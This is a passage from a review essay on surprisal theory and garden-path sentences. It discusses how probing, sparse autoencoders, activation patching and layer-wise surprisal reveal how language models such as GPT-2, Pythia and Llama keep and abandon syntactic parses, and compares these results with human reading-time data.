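Cotterell compares the problem to "survival of the fittest", which is an empty phrase if "fittest" just means "those that survive". Philosophers of biology answered this objection by tying fitness to an organism's traits and surroundings, which biologists can examine before they know how many offspring it has. Surprisal theory similarly needs a source of probabilities other than the reading times it is meant to explain.

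According to Cotterell, researchers long had such a source without saying so. They assumed that the right probabilities were those of the text people write, so a better language model should predict reading times better. Oh and Schuler found that larger models predict them worse, which contradicts this, at least if larger models are closer to the true statistics of text.

Defenders can reply that a sensible reader would learn the statistics of the language only as far as memory and time allow, so we should expect a slightly worse language model to fit best. Cotterell accepts this reply only if they say in advance what the limits are, because otherwise they can blame every failure on some limit they hadn't thought of. Lossy-context surprisal partly meets this condition, because Hahn and colleagues worked out, without fitting to reading times, which words a reader with limited memory should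 keep. The GPT-2 model it uses still has no such justification.

*The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) found a similar problem when people read ordinary text twice. Under surprisal theory, probabilities on the second reading should take the first into account. But language models given the text twice produce surprisals near zero, which don't predict reading times at all, while surprisals calculated as though the text were new still do. This may only be a result of the models' superhuman memory, but it could also mean that reading times reflect more than surprisal, contrary to Levy's "causal bottleneck".

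Yoshida and colleagues suggest two ways to make surprisal theory easier to refute. The first is to restrict how a model may get its probabilities, for example by training it only on natural text, perhaps no more than a person encounters. Their own trained models would not qualify. Models that would qualify have already failed, including the grammar-based ones that Timkey, Dillon and Linzen trained on 100 million words. So the strict version of the theory is testable and, on the evidence so far, wrong about garden paths. Cotterell doubts the rule itself, because with so little text the results depend heavily on the design of the network, and what children hear may not be a good guide to how adults read.

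### What kind of theory is surprisal theory?

Yoshida and colleagues' second suggestion relies on a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr made in 1982. Marr argued that we can explain a system such as the brain at three levels:

- **Computational:** what problem it solves, and why. A reader might be keeping track of how likely each interpretation is.
- **Algorithmic:** what it represents and which steps it follows. A reader might keep two parses and drop the rest.
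- **Implementational:** how neurons, or some other hardware, carry out those steps.

Most supporters of surprisal theory treat it as a computational theory, meaning that it predicts how hard a word is to process without describing how the brain produces that difficulty. Yoshida and colleagues argue that, on this view, surprisal and repair can both be correct. The probabilities describe the problem readers solve, and readers may solve it by building one parse and repairing it when it fails.

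If the probabilities need not correspond to anything in the reader's head, and researchers may adjust them to fit the delay, then this reconciliation leaves no experiment that could distinguish surprisal theory from repair. The second suggestion is to claim instead that readers hold competing parses in mind, each with a probability. Surprisal theory and repair would then contradict each other, since a reader who already has the correct parse doesn't need to build it. But researchers would have to find those parses and their probabilities in the brain.

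Futrell, Gibson and Levy argued in 2020 that surprisal theory benefits from not depending on any particular representation. In *Surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo and colleagues see this independence as a weakness. To show how much models differ internally, they compared the top predictions of GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa at successive stages of processing. GPT-2 and Pythia ended with closely matched probabilities (a correlation of 0.92) but reached them differently. Many of GPT-2's early predictions were real words, but few of Pythia's were.

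That is a weak objection to a computational theory, which allows different procedures to give the same answer. Cotterell thinks the argument would count against any attempt to measure a computational theory, and complains that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues never define a "black box".

Their criticism of how researchers judge success is stronger. In 2025 the compilers of the Natural Stories Corpus, a popular set of self-paced reading times, announced that they had released the times shifted by one word. More than 120 papers had cited the corpus, and surprisal had predicted its reading times well. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues ask what a good fit can show if surprisal fits even times attached to the wrong words. Part of the explanation for the fit is that many studies also include the surprisal of neighbouring words, which can compensate for a shift. But if a measure can fit misaligned times, we can't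 learn much from its fit about where difficulty arises, which is the reason for studying garden paths.

Slaats and Martin (2025) explain the easy fit in *What's Surprising About Surprisal*. They trained one LSTM on film subtitles and another on the same sentences with the words in random order. The two models' surprisals correlated at 0.91, so most of the variation came from how common each word is and very little from grammar. They also give a Dutch example in which a word in a sensible sentence and a word in one that needs correcting have nearly equal surprisals. A simple three-word model assigns 15.4 bits to *goldfish* in "a goldfish was lying in the street" and 14.9 to *men* in the ungrammatical "a men was lying in the street".

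The Dutch example doesn't refute surprisal theory, which is about difficulty, not grammaticality. But the example suggests what might be missing from the theory's account of garden paths, where readers also have to correct something. Slaats and Martin propose that probability is a cue that helps readers find the structure, and that building the structure is a separate process. This fits Timkey and colleagues' suggestion that a spike in surprisal triggers the repair.

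Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, see surprisal theory as a repeat of a 1960s theory that predicted a sentence's difficulty from the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. That theory worked for some constructions but had too many exceptions. They want models of the steps readers go through, with probability as one ingredient. Yoshida and colleagues cite Adrian Staub's 2025 review, *Predictability in Language Comprehension*, for the case against reducing garden-path difficulty to surprisal. The review distinguishes surprisal theory from the surprisal values that language models supply. This means that a bad model's failure doesn't refute the theory, but also that a good fit from one model is not enough to confirm it.

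The best general defence of surprisal theory is that no theory makes predictions by itself. Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration can't predict the planets' motion without a law of gravity. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that we should judge a theory by whether the assumptions added to it lead to new discoveries or merely explain away failures. Astronomers found Neptune after proposing an unseen planet to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. They proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist. Cotterell thinks recent work on surprisal looks more like the search for Vulcan.

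That criticism is fair so far for garden paths, but it seems harsh on lossy-context surprisal, which did well on nested clauses. Independent evidence could still support Yoshida and colleagues' models. One test would be whether the trained models, without any changes, predict when readers in Timkey and colleagues' eye-tracking study looked back at earlier text.

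## What happens inside a language model when it reads a garden-path sentence?

When people reach *remained*, they can look back at *fed* and reinterpret it. GPT-2 can't do this because it is a causal transformer, so it processes each word using earlier words but never later ones. For every token, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers) and updates it through a series of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2. At each layer, attention adds information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the model uses the top layer's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token. These vectors are the model's internal states, and they don't change once the model has computed them.

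In the NP/Z sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the model has already computed its states for *the deer* when it reaches *ran*. Those states are identical to the ones it would have computed if *the deer* had been the object of *hunted*, because the words up to that point are the same. The states for *ran* can draw on them but can't change them. The model also puts every word through the same number of layers, so a hard word takes no more steps than an easy one. Anything like reanalysis would have to show up in the states for *ran* and the words after it, not as a delay. *Priors in Time* (2025) contrasts people, who can backtrack, with language models, which have to reach the correct parse going forward.

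Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, illustrate how that could work. They used a probe, a small model trained to read a property, here the parse, from another network's states. Their probe learns a measure of distance that is small for words that are close in the sentence's tree. Joining the words by the shortest links then gives a tree. For "Even though the band left the party", the tree joins *party* to *left*, as its object. If the next word is *went*, its state is closer to *party* than the state for *left* is, so the shortest links now join *party* to *went*, even though the states for the earlier words haven't changed.

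### Both readings before the disambiguating word

An early method for finding out which readings a model allows was to have it complete the sentence. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) generated 100 continuations for each of 20 NP/S and 20 NP/Z openings, using the smallest GPT-2 and the Wikipedia LSTM. They then used a parser to classify each continuation by the reading it implied. After NP/S openings such as "The employees understood the contract", an average of 27% of GPT-2's continuations made *the contract* the subject of an embedded clause. After NP/Z openings, only 3% took the reading that people find difficult. The LSTM's figures were 19% and 4%.

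These percentages help explain why the predicted slowdowns are so small. As in the earlier example with *remained*, the correct parse's share limits the surprisal gap. The limit is log₂(1/0.27), or 1.9 bits, for a typical NP/S opening and log₂(1/0.03), or 5.1 bits, for NP/Z. At 2 milliseconds per bit, the slowdowns can be at most about 4 and 10 milliseconds.

After the disambiguating word, nearly all the continuations fitted the correct reading, but some NP/Z continuations mixed the correct and incorrect readings. Given "As the couple danced the tango began", GPT-2 added a comma and "the paparazzi swooned", as if the sentence still needed a main clause. Aina and Linzen estimate that 25% of GPT-2's continuations and 8% of the LSTM's had this problem. GPT-2 hardly ever wrote this way when the opening already had a comma after *danced*, so the wrong parse seems to have influenced these continuations,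 even though the added comma could be read as joining two main clauses.

Larger models don't necessarily recover better. Cao and Schuler (2025, *Are Larger Language Models Better at Disambiguation?*) applied the same method to another ambiguity, between complement clauses and relative clauses, and found that larger models resolved it less well.

Continuations show what a model predicts, but not whether its predictions depend on anything like a parse. Eisape and colleagues tested this by changing GPT-2's internal states. They trained new probes to identify the steps of a simple parser, which at each step either links two words or moves on to the next word. They then gradually adjusted the states until the probe gave more probability to one parse, and checked whether GPT-2's predictions changed to match.

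With one of Eisape and colleagues' three types of probe, moving GPT-2's internal states towards the correct NP/Z parse made continuations that fit that parse more likely, by about eightfold at the most responsive layer. (The paper also gives this increase as 3 nats, which would be about twentyfold. Eightfold is 3 bits, and a nat, the unit of surprisal with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits.) Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms, but they are still better evidence than the trees alone because they show that GPT-2's next-word predictions depend on something the probe found.

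### Features for each reading

A probe finds only what researchers train it to find. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, started instead from features that nobody had chosen in advance. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a state down into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given word, and then rebuilds the state from the list:

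features = ReLU(W₁ × (state − b₁) + b₂)

rebuilt state = W₂ × features + b₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ by rewarding accurate reconstruction and penalising active features, so each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

The main experiments used Pythia-70m, a very small transformer, with autoencoders of 32,768 features each. To find the features that matter for a garden path, Hanna and Mueller gave the model openings such as "After the politician signed the bill" and defined a score:

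score = P(comma) − P(*was*)

A comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, and *was* fits the one in which the bill is the subject of the next clause. For NP/S sentences, they used a full stop instead of the comma. A feature matters if switching it off changes the score a lot. Testing every feature that way would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect by multiplying its activation by the average slope of the score with respect to that activation, measured at several values between zero and the actual activation.

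This left 65 features for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S, and Hanna and Mueller labelled them by hand from the text that activated each most strongly. Most were in the early layers and detected a particular word. One responded to *the*, which is odd because *the* favours neither reading. In the later layers, many features responded to syntax. One was active wherever a subordinate clause could end, which is after *bill* in the wrong reading and after *signed* in the correct one. Another was active on subjects of embedded clauses, and a third on objects and nouns in prepositional phrases.

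To check that the model uses these features, the researchers set them by hand. In NP/Z openings, they turned subject features up and object features off at *bill*, and moved the end of the clause back to *signed*. This reversed the model's usual preference for the wrong reading. In NP/S openings, where this model normally favours the correct reading, the opposite changes made it favour the wrong one. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features had no effect.

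Features for both readings were active on the same ambiguous openings. Their average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and over half the features for each reading were active. Probes like those of Eisape and colleagues also gave moderate probability to both parses at every layer except the last, where the probes worked badly. The feature results go further than the sampled continuations by showing that subject and object features are both present at *bill*, before the model has produced any continuation.

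However, the selected features leave out important parts of the mechanism for both NP/S and NP/Z. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of the full model's preference these features reproduced by themselves, where 1 is a perfect match, and got 0.20 for NP/S and 3.48 for NP/Z. The researchers also excluded MV/RR, the construction people find hardest, because neither *was* nor a full stop was likely to come next in the unambiguous version.

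### Why answering a question uses different features

If a model relies on these features to interpret a sentence, it should use them again to answer questions about the sentence's meaning. Hanna and Mueller tested this with questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled". Pythia-70m tended to give the same answer to every question, so they switched to Gemma-2-2b, a larger model that answered better than chance.

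They considered whether the model might reuse its earlier subject and object features, keeping some and ignoring others (repair), or build new syntactic features after the disambiguating word (reanalysis). They found little sign of either. Of all the features that mattered for predicting the next word or for answering questions, none mattered for both tasks in NP/S sentences, and 0.2% did in NP/Z sentences. Turning the subject and object features up or down barely affected the answers. Most of the features with the greatest influence on the answers were unrelated to syntax and pushed towards *Yes* or *No*. Some of those that promoted *Yes* were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

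The overlap is low partly because Hanna and Mueller chose the second set of features by their effect on P(Yes) − P(No), which naturally selects features that favour one of those words. The failed interventions are stronger evidence. If the answers depended on the features that had reversed the next-word predictions, changing those features should have changed the answers too. But the model could still be using syntactic information that the autoencoder doesn't isolate.

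*Priors in Time* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Its researchers grouped the words of "The old man the boat" by the similarity of their features in Gemma-2-2B. Standard sparse features gave the misleading reading, with *man* as a noun. A second method separates the part of each state that is predictable from earlier words from the part that is new, and features from the predictable part gave the correct grouping, with *man* as the verb. So one method can miss a parse that another finds in the same model. The researchers did not alter these features to test whether the model's predictions for garden-path sentences depend on them.

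### Trees and attention at the disambiguating word

In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) counted how often the probed tree changes when the disambiguating word arrives. They tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa-large on 24 sentences like the one about the deer. RoBERTa is not causal, meaning that its state for each word draws on words on both sides, so it computes new states for *the deer* when *ran* is added.

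| Model | Correct tree after the disambiguating verb | Correct tree at the end | Correct tree at the end, with a comma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 29.2% | 45.8% | 62.5% |

The model that can revise its earlier states reaches the correct tree more often, as expected, but the models also differ in size and training, so this isn't a clean test of revision. In the last column, a comma after *hunted* removes nearly all the ambiguity, yet the probe finds the correct tree in only half of GPT-2's sentences. Some of the apparent failures in the other columns therefore probably come from the probe. The sample is also small, with only 24 sentences, so a figure of 12.5% represents three of them.

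Li and colleagues also looked at attention weights in RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-2. For each attention head, they took the weight between *deer* and *ran*, which are linked in the correct reading, and subtracted the weight between *deer* and *hunted*, which are linked in the wrong one. Some heads had positive values, and some values rose when the sentence had a comma. Li and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it is hard to conclude much from it. LLaMA-2 has 1,600 heads, so some would give the correct pair more weight by chance. LLaMA-2 is also a causal model, in which words can't attend to later words, so the first weight is for attention from *ran* to *deer* and the second is for attention from *deer* to *hunted*. Each word's weights sum to one, and *ran* comes later in the sentence, so its attention is spread over more words.

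### What the abandoned parse does to the next sentence

All these studies look at the garden-path sentence itself. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, asked whether the wrong parse still affects what a model predicts after the sentence has ended. The method comes from research on priming, the tendency of people to reuse a structure they have just read or heard. Ding gave 24 open models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, a garden-path sentence followed by the start of another sentence, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". The two never shared a content word. The main measure is how strongly a model favours *the baby* as the object of *washed*:

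object preference = log P(…washed the baby,) − log P(…washed, the baby)

Both versions contain the same words and one comma. Only the comma's position differs, and it decides whether the nurse washed the baby.

Ding used four versions of the first sentence because comparing only the scores after a garden-path sentence and its control would not work. The control has a comma after the verb, and a model might just copy the previous sentence's punctuation.

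| First sentence | Comma? | Can the verb take an object? |
|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | no | yes |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | no | no |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | yes | yes |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | yes | no |

The residue, as Ding calls what remains of the abandoned parse, is the difference between two differences:

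residue = (*hunted* − *slept*, without commas) − (*hunted* − *slept*, with commas)

Each subtraction compares sentences with the same punctuation, and both subtractions use the same pair of verbs, so the general effects of a missing comma and of a particular verb cancel. The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, which is when a model would build the wrong parse and have to abandon it.

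The residue averaged 0.72 nats over the 22 models tested in every priming experiment, and was positive in all of them. An increase of 0.72 nats roughly doubles the odds, so if the odds of the object reading of *the baby* would otherwise be 3 to 1, they rise to about 6 to 1. The residue was 76% as large as the effect Ding found with sentences in which the deer really is the object, such as "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". It was also positive in every model on two further sets of sentences, with medians of 0.36 and 1.05 nats.

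Two checks tested simpler explanations of the residue. The first is that a model might learn from the first sentence that the writer leaves out commas after verbs like *hunted*. The residue was still 0.47 nats when measured against sentences like "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", which also lacks the comma but where *they* can't be an object. Most of the residue therefore depends on a noun phrase that could have been an object. The second is that the string *hunted the deer* might produce the residue even when *the deer* can't be the object. In "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", the same string produced a median of only 12% of the residue, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The proximity of the words therefore accounts for some of the effect, at least in several of the stronger models.

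### An opposite effect

Psycholinguists have two main explanations of priming. One is that a structure stays active for a while, which makes it easier to use again. The other is that people learn from their errors, adjusting their expectations more after a bigger surprise. For an ordinary sentence, both predict that people will reuse the structure. For a garden-path sentence, they make opposite predictions about the parse the reader abandoned. The first predicts more reuse because that parse was active, while the second predicts less because the error should teach the reader not to expect it as much.

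Ding found both effects in the same models. The second effect shows up in the surprisal of the disambiguating word when the next sentence is also a garden path, such as "While the nurse washed the baby cried". *Cried* should become more surprising if the first garden path makes the model favour objects, but less surprising if the model has adapted to the correct structure. These changes nearly cancelled on average, leaving a net change of 0.05 nats, though the net change was reliably positive in five models and reliably negative in four.

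Differences between sentences distinguished them. The residue was larger when a model more strongly expected an object after the first verb. In 21 of the 22 models, the residue on *cried* was smaller when the first garden path's disambiguating word was more surprising. Ding then varied only how each first sentence continued, keeping its start the same so that the model would build the wrong parse equally strongly. More surprising continuations again reduced the residue in the three models where Ding expected this from the earlier analysis, but not in the two where Ding didn't.

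### Which words' states carry each effect?

The states for *the deer* never change, so when the model processes later text, it could be getting the wrong parse directly from them. Or it could be relying on the states for *ran into the woods*, which it computed after the correct parse became clear. Activation patching can distinguish these possibilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple example. A model reads "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and should continue with *actor*. Researchers run it again with *linguist* in place of *actor*, copy the state for one word at one layer from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. If the answer changes to *linguist*, that state carried the information that determined the answer.

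Ding copied states from the sentence with a comma, where *the deer* is already a subject, into the garden-path sentence, which has no comma. The table gives results for five of the nine models tested. The first two numeric columns show how much of the residue in object preference remained, and the last two show how much the residue in surprisal at *cried* changed, in nats.

| Model | Left after replacing *the deer* | Left after replacing *ran into the woods* | Change in surprisal residue, *the deer* | Change in surprisal residue, *ran into the woods* |
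|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% | −0.26 | +0.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 89% | −0.55 | +0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 103% | −0.83 | +1.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 96% | −1.11 | +2.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% | −0.79 | +1.46 |

The abandoned parse remains mostly in the states for *the deer*. Replacing those states removed almost all of the residue in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, though the uncertainty ranges allow for about a fifth of it to remain. Replacing the later words' states left the residue largely intact or even increased it, because the models need those states to adapt to the correct structure. Without them, *cried* becomes much more surprising.

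Patching can mislead if the copied states also carry other information. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that its results depend on the choice of sentences, on how much researchers replace at once and on what they measure. Here, the new states might carry information about the comma, so Ding also took states from "While the man slept the deer…", which has no comma and no object. The residue still fell to between 4% and 47% in the seven models tested. Copying in states for *the deer* from another context where it was still an object left 70% to 111% of the residue. The drop therefore comes from removing the object role, not from disturbing the network.

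In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, replacing the states for *the deer* only in the upper half of the layers had no effect, so the lower half must pass information about the abandoned parse to later words.

The persistence also occurs outside syntax. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday", and eight still gave the old value, here Thursday, more probability than they should have. But in six of the nine, the old value reached the answer through later words, including the correction itself, rather than directly from the sentence that first stated it. So the route Ding found for garden paths doesn't apply to all information that later text overrides.

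### The same test in people

People also reuse a parse they have given up. In *The activation of inappropriate analyses in garden-path sentences*, Van Gompel, Pickering and colleagues (2006) asked people to complete openings such as "While the nurse washed" right after reading a garden-path sentence. In the first of their three experiments, 33.6% of completions gave the verb an object after a garden-path sentence, compared with 29.1% after a version with a comma.

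The same comparison gives the opposite result in many models. In Llama-3.1-70B, garden-path sentences lowered the share of completions with an object by 17.6 percentage points. This happens because models imitate the first sentence and write their own garden-path sentences, without the comma, in up to 29% of completions. With those completions removed, the difference was positive in all 12 models that Ding sampled from, with a median of 10 points. The human participants spoke their completions aloud, so punctuation couldn't affect them in this way. Ding's controlled measure gives a residue of 5 points, but this can't be compared directly with the human figure of 4.5 because the human measure had no such controls.

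Psycholinguists disagree about why the wrong parse lingers in people. *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery et al., 2013) lists several proposals: readers may not finish the reanalysis, they may keep a memory of the first structure, or its meaning may persist. A causal transformer resembles the second proposal almost by construction, since it keeps the states it computed for earlier words and later words can still draw on them. It shows how a memory trace could produce priming, but it isn't evidence that priming works the same way in people, who can forget the first structure or go back and process the words again.

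To separate the two explanations of priming in people, Ding suggests keeping the start of a garden-path sentence the same and varying only how surprising its continuation is. A more surprising continuation should make the next garden path easier if people learn from their errors, but should make no difference if the old parse merely stays active. Nobody has reported running this experiment on human readers.

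### Is this reanalysis?

None of these methods has shown a model reanalysing a sentence, in the sense of giving up one parse and building another. A probe shows only that another network can extract the information from the model's states. Ding's probe could tell whether *the deer* was an object or a subject with 96% to 99% accuracy in all seven models tested. But when Ding moved the states towards "subject" along the direction the probe had learned, this removed more of the residue than random directions did in only three of the seven. Much of what the models use when processing later text lies elsewhere in their states.

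Patching provides stronger evidence because it shows which states later predictions depend on, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at those states. The states for *ran into the woods* clearly carry some information about the correct structure. The model might have detected that the first parse failed and built a new one, or it might have had both parses available all along and shifted weight from one to the other at *ran*, as Levy's theory describes.

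Hanna and Mueller's results favour the second, at least for small models and for NP/Z and NP/S sentences, because features for the correct reading were already active before the disambiguating word. A stronger test would need garden-path sentences in which those features are inactive until that word appears. If patching showed that they then became active because the first parse had failed, that would look much more like the repair that Frazier and Rayner described. MV/RR sentences would be the natural place to start, since readers slow down most on them and Hanna and Mueller had to leave them out.

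## Do a model's internal states predict reading better than its final surprisal?

Patching shows which of a model's states affect its later predictions, but not whether those states are related to how long people take to read a word. To test that, researchers turn the states into a number for each word and add it to the usual regression for reading times, alongside word length, frequency and surprisal. If the number improves predictions of reading times that the regression wasn't fitted to, the states contain information about reading times that final surprisal leaves out.

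Researchers prefer a single number to the whole internal state because even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers per word at every layer, and a regression with that many predictors can fit a lot by chance. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, report that Lin and colleagues found that whole states from larger models fit better mostly because they had more dimensions, and that untrained networks of the same size reproduced much of the fit. They also cite a more favourable result from Tsipidi and colleagues, who found that states from early layers predicted the first visit to a word better than surprisal did.

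A measure that fits reading of ordinary text better may not predict garden-path effects better. It could fit ordinary reading well because it reflects how rare each word is, yet predict no garden-path effect, because the control sentence contains the same words.

### Surprisal from inner layers

A transformer normally computes next-word probabilities only from its top layer. The logit lens applies the same final calculation to a lower layer, as if the model stopped there:

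P_layer(next word) = softmax(W × normalised state at that layer)

The matrix W turns a state into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. W is suited to the top layer's states but may work poorly on those of lower layers, so a variant called the tuned lens first applies a correction learned separately for each layer.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, used both lenses on models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer's surprisal improved the fit to reading times or brain responses in 15 sets of human data. The table gives some of their results with the logit lens, averaged over models. The gains in fit are multiplied by 1,000 and are comparable only within a row.

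| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee newspaper corpus, first visit | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| UCL sentences from novels, self-paced reading | 24.5 | 18.8 | 1.8 |
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| Fillers from an earlier experiment, self-paced reading | 7.4 | 15.3 | 15.8 |
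| Fillers from an earlier experiment, Maze | 4.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |

For ordinary text, early layers usually fit first-visit and self-paced times best, while late layers best fit the slower Maze responses. Later layers also tend to fit the N400 better. Kuribayashi and colleagues' paper first appeared before the compilers of Natural Stories corrected the one-word shift in that corpus's self-paced times, but the UCL sentences show the same pattern, so the shift can't fully explain it. For the fillers, though, later layers fit even the self-paced times better. Kuribayashi and colleagues suspect that those sentences were more complex.

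When the researchers used each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fitted reading as well as smaller ones or better, contrary to the finding that larger models fit worse. The exception was the Maze data from Natural Stories, where larger models still did worse.

Picking the best layer after seeing the data favours large models, because they have more layers to choose from. Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore counted how many inner layers beat the best final-layer score in the same model family. On the datasets where the reversal was strongest, typically about 80% of the inner layers in billion-parameter models did, so the result doesn't depend on a single layer. The result is less certain outside English. In eye-tracking data from 13 languages, the last layer was rarely the best, but larger models still fitted the data worse in several languages.

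Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, ran a stricter test with 12 newer models and people reading English as a second language. They chose the layer using 11 texts and tested it on the twelfth. The chosen layer generally predicted reading better than the final one, but the improvements were small.

Surprisal from inner layers may fit reading times better because it reflects simpler statistics. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers closely follows the statistics of word pairs, while later layers make more use of the wider context. The best inner layer improved reading-time predictions mainly for long and uncommon words, whose surprisal is too low in large models. This fits Michaelov and Levy's proposal that ordinary reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics. It also suggests that early layers will do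 poorly on garden paths, where word pairs alone predict no slowdown.

Later layers fit slower measures, but the evidence that they also fit rereading is mixed. Kuribayashi and colleagues added second-pass reading time and the P600 in an exploratory analysis, and could not confirm that slower responses match later layers. Those two measures are closer to repair than anything in the table. Hayakawa and Saggion did find that total time on a word, which includes later returns to it, fitted deeper layers than first-visit time. Among readers with large vocabularies, this held in all 12 models, but the average shift was only a twentieth of the model's depth.

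### Attention as a sign of competition

Many psycholinguists think that when people read a verb, they retrieve its subject or object from memory by looking for a word with the right features, and that similar words compete. Attention in a transformer is loosely similar, because it gives more weight to earlier words that match what the current word needs. If the weight is spread over several words, that may be a sign of competition. Attention entropy measures the spread:

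attention entropy = −Σ weight × log₂(weight)

An attention head processing *called* in "The firemen that the residents called" might give weight to only four earlier words. One possible pattern gives *residents* 0.94 and the other three words 0.02 each. Another gives *firemen* and *residents* 0.48 each and the other two words 0.02 each.

focused: 0.94 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.02 × 5.64 = 0.42 bits

split: 2 × 0.48 × 1.06 + 2 × 0.02 × 5.64 = 1.24 bits

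Equal weights on all four words would give the maximum entropy of 2 bits. Van Schijndel and Linzen tried a different kind of entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next word.

In 2021, Ryu and Lewis used attention entropy from GPT-2 to study sentences in which a second, similar noun interferes with agreement, and in 2025 they studied relative clauses. Dotlačil and Takmaz (2026), in *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, report that Ryu and Lewis found higher attention entropy at the verb in object relatives than in subject relatives, while GPT-2's surprisal there did not differ. At the noun phrase before the verb, surprisal predicted the difficulty and attention entropy did not.

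Dotlačil and Takmaz tested 24 pairs of such sentences with a transformer that runs the same layer six times. Each run is roughly a step towards lower "energy", a number meant to be low when a word fits its context. At the verb, surprisal again showed no difference. On the fifth run, attention entropy and energy were both higher in object relatives, and the differences were 12.8 and 15.3 times their standard errors. Adding energy to surprisal and attention entropy also improved predictions of reading times in three collections of ordinary text.

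They suggest that energy could replace both other measures, but its relation to attention entropy complicates this. Part of the energy is the sum of the attention entropy and the average match between the current word and the words it attends to, multiplied by −1. Spreading attention more widely therefore lowers this part of the energy, but if wider attention reflects difficulty, it should raise it. Energy can still be higher in hard sentences if the matches there are poor enough to outweigh the effect of wider attention.

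The evidence from relative clauses also calls for caution. First, *called* takes one noun as its subject and the other as its object, so a correct analysis might itself require splitting attention between them. Second, attention entropy correctly predicts difficulty at the verb, but in eye tracking most of the difficulty of object relatives comes earlier, at *the* and the noun.

In 2022, Oh and Schuler tested two kinds of attention measures on ordinary text: entropy, and how far GPT-2's attention pattern shifts from one word to the next. One measure of this distance adds up the absolute changes in the weights. If the focused pattern above turned into the split one, the weight on *residents* would fall by 0.46 and the weight on *firemen* would rise by 0.46, for a distance of 0.92. The entropy and distance measures both improved predictions of self-paced reading and eye-tracking times beyond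 what GPT-2's surprisal achieved alone.

### When a prediction settles

A model can assign two words the same final surprisal but reach it at different layers. In *Signatures of Human-Like Processing in Transformer Forward Passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) studied such differences in recall, categorisation and reasoning tasks, but used no reading data. According to Riccio and Maturo, measures such as the layer after which a model's answer stops changing improved predictions of people's response times over those from the final layer alone.

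Riccio and Maturo applied the idea to reading. They used the tuned lens to calculate each word's surprisal at every layer, and then found the average depth at which it changes:

resolution depth = Σ (depth of step × size of change) / Σ size of change

Depth runs from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top, and a change in surprisal across a layer is assigned the depth of that layer's midpoint. Suppose a word's surprisal in a four-layer network starts at 16 bits and ends at 8. The resolution depth is 0.125 if the whole drop happens at the first layer and 0.875 if it happens at the last.

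Across ten models and eight English datasets with about 82,000 words, people read words with a higher resolution depth more slowly than equally surprising words that settled earlier. They also read the next word more slowly. At a given surprisal, the words that settled late tended to be short and common, such as *and*, *in* and *for*. The gain in predicting reading times disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, so it depends on which layers the changes happen in.

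The gain was only about 2% of what surprisal contributes, though, and it came from one dataset for GPT-2 and a different one for Pythia. When Riccio and Maturo treated the eight datasets as a sample of all possible ones, the average gain was no longer distinguishable from zero, although it was distinguishable from the shuffled version's.

Such an effect is in principle a problem for surprisal theory, because under Levy's causal bottleneck a word's difficulty depends only on its probability. But Riccio and Maturo point out that resolution depth may simply correct the estimate of that probability, if people's expectations lie between the predictions from different layers.

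The effect also looks too small to explain rereading. In the dataset where GPT-2 did best, an increase of one standard deviation lengthened go-past time on the next word by at most 1.6%. A standard deviation is roughly 0.1, so even an increase from 0 to 1 would add only about 17%. In Timkey and colleagues' data, go-past times were more than twice as long in garden paths as in equally surprising fillers. The comparison is rough, partly because the two studies define go-past time slightly differently, but the gap is large.

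### Tests on garden-path sentences

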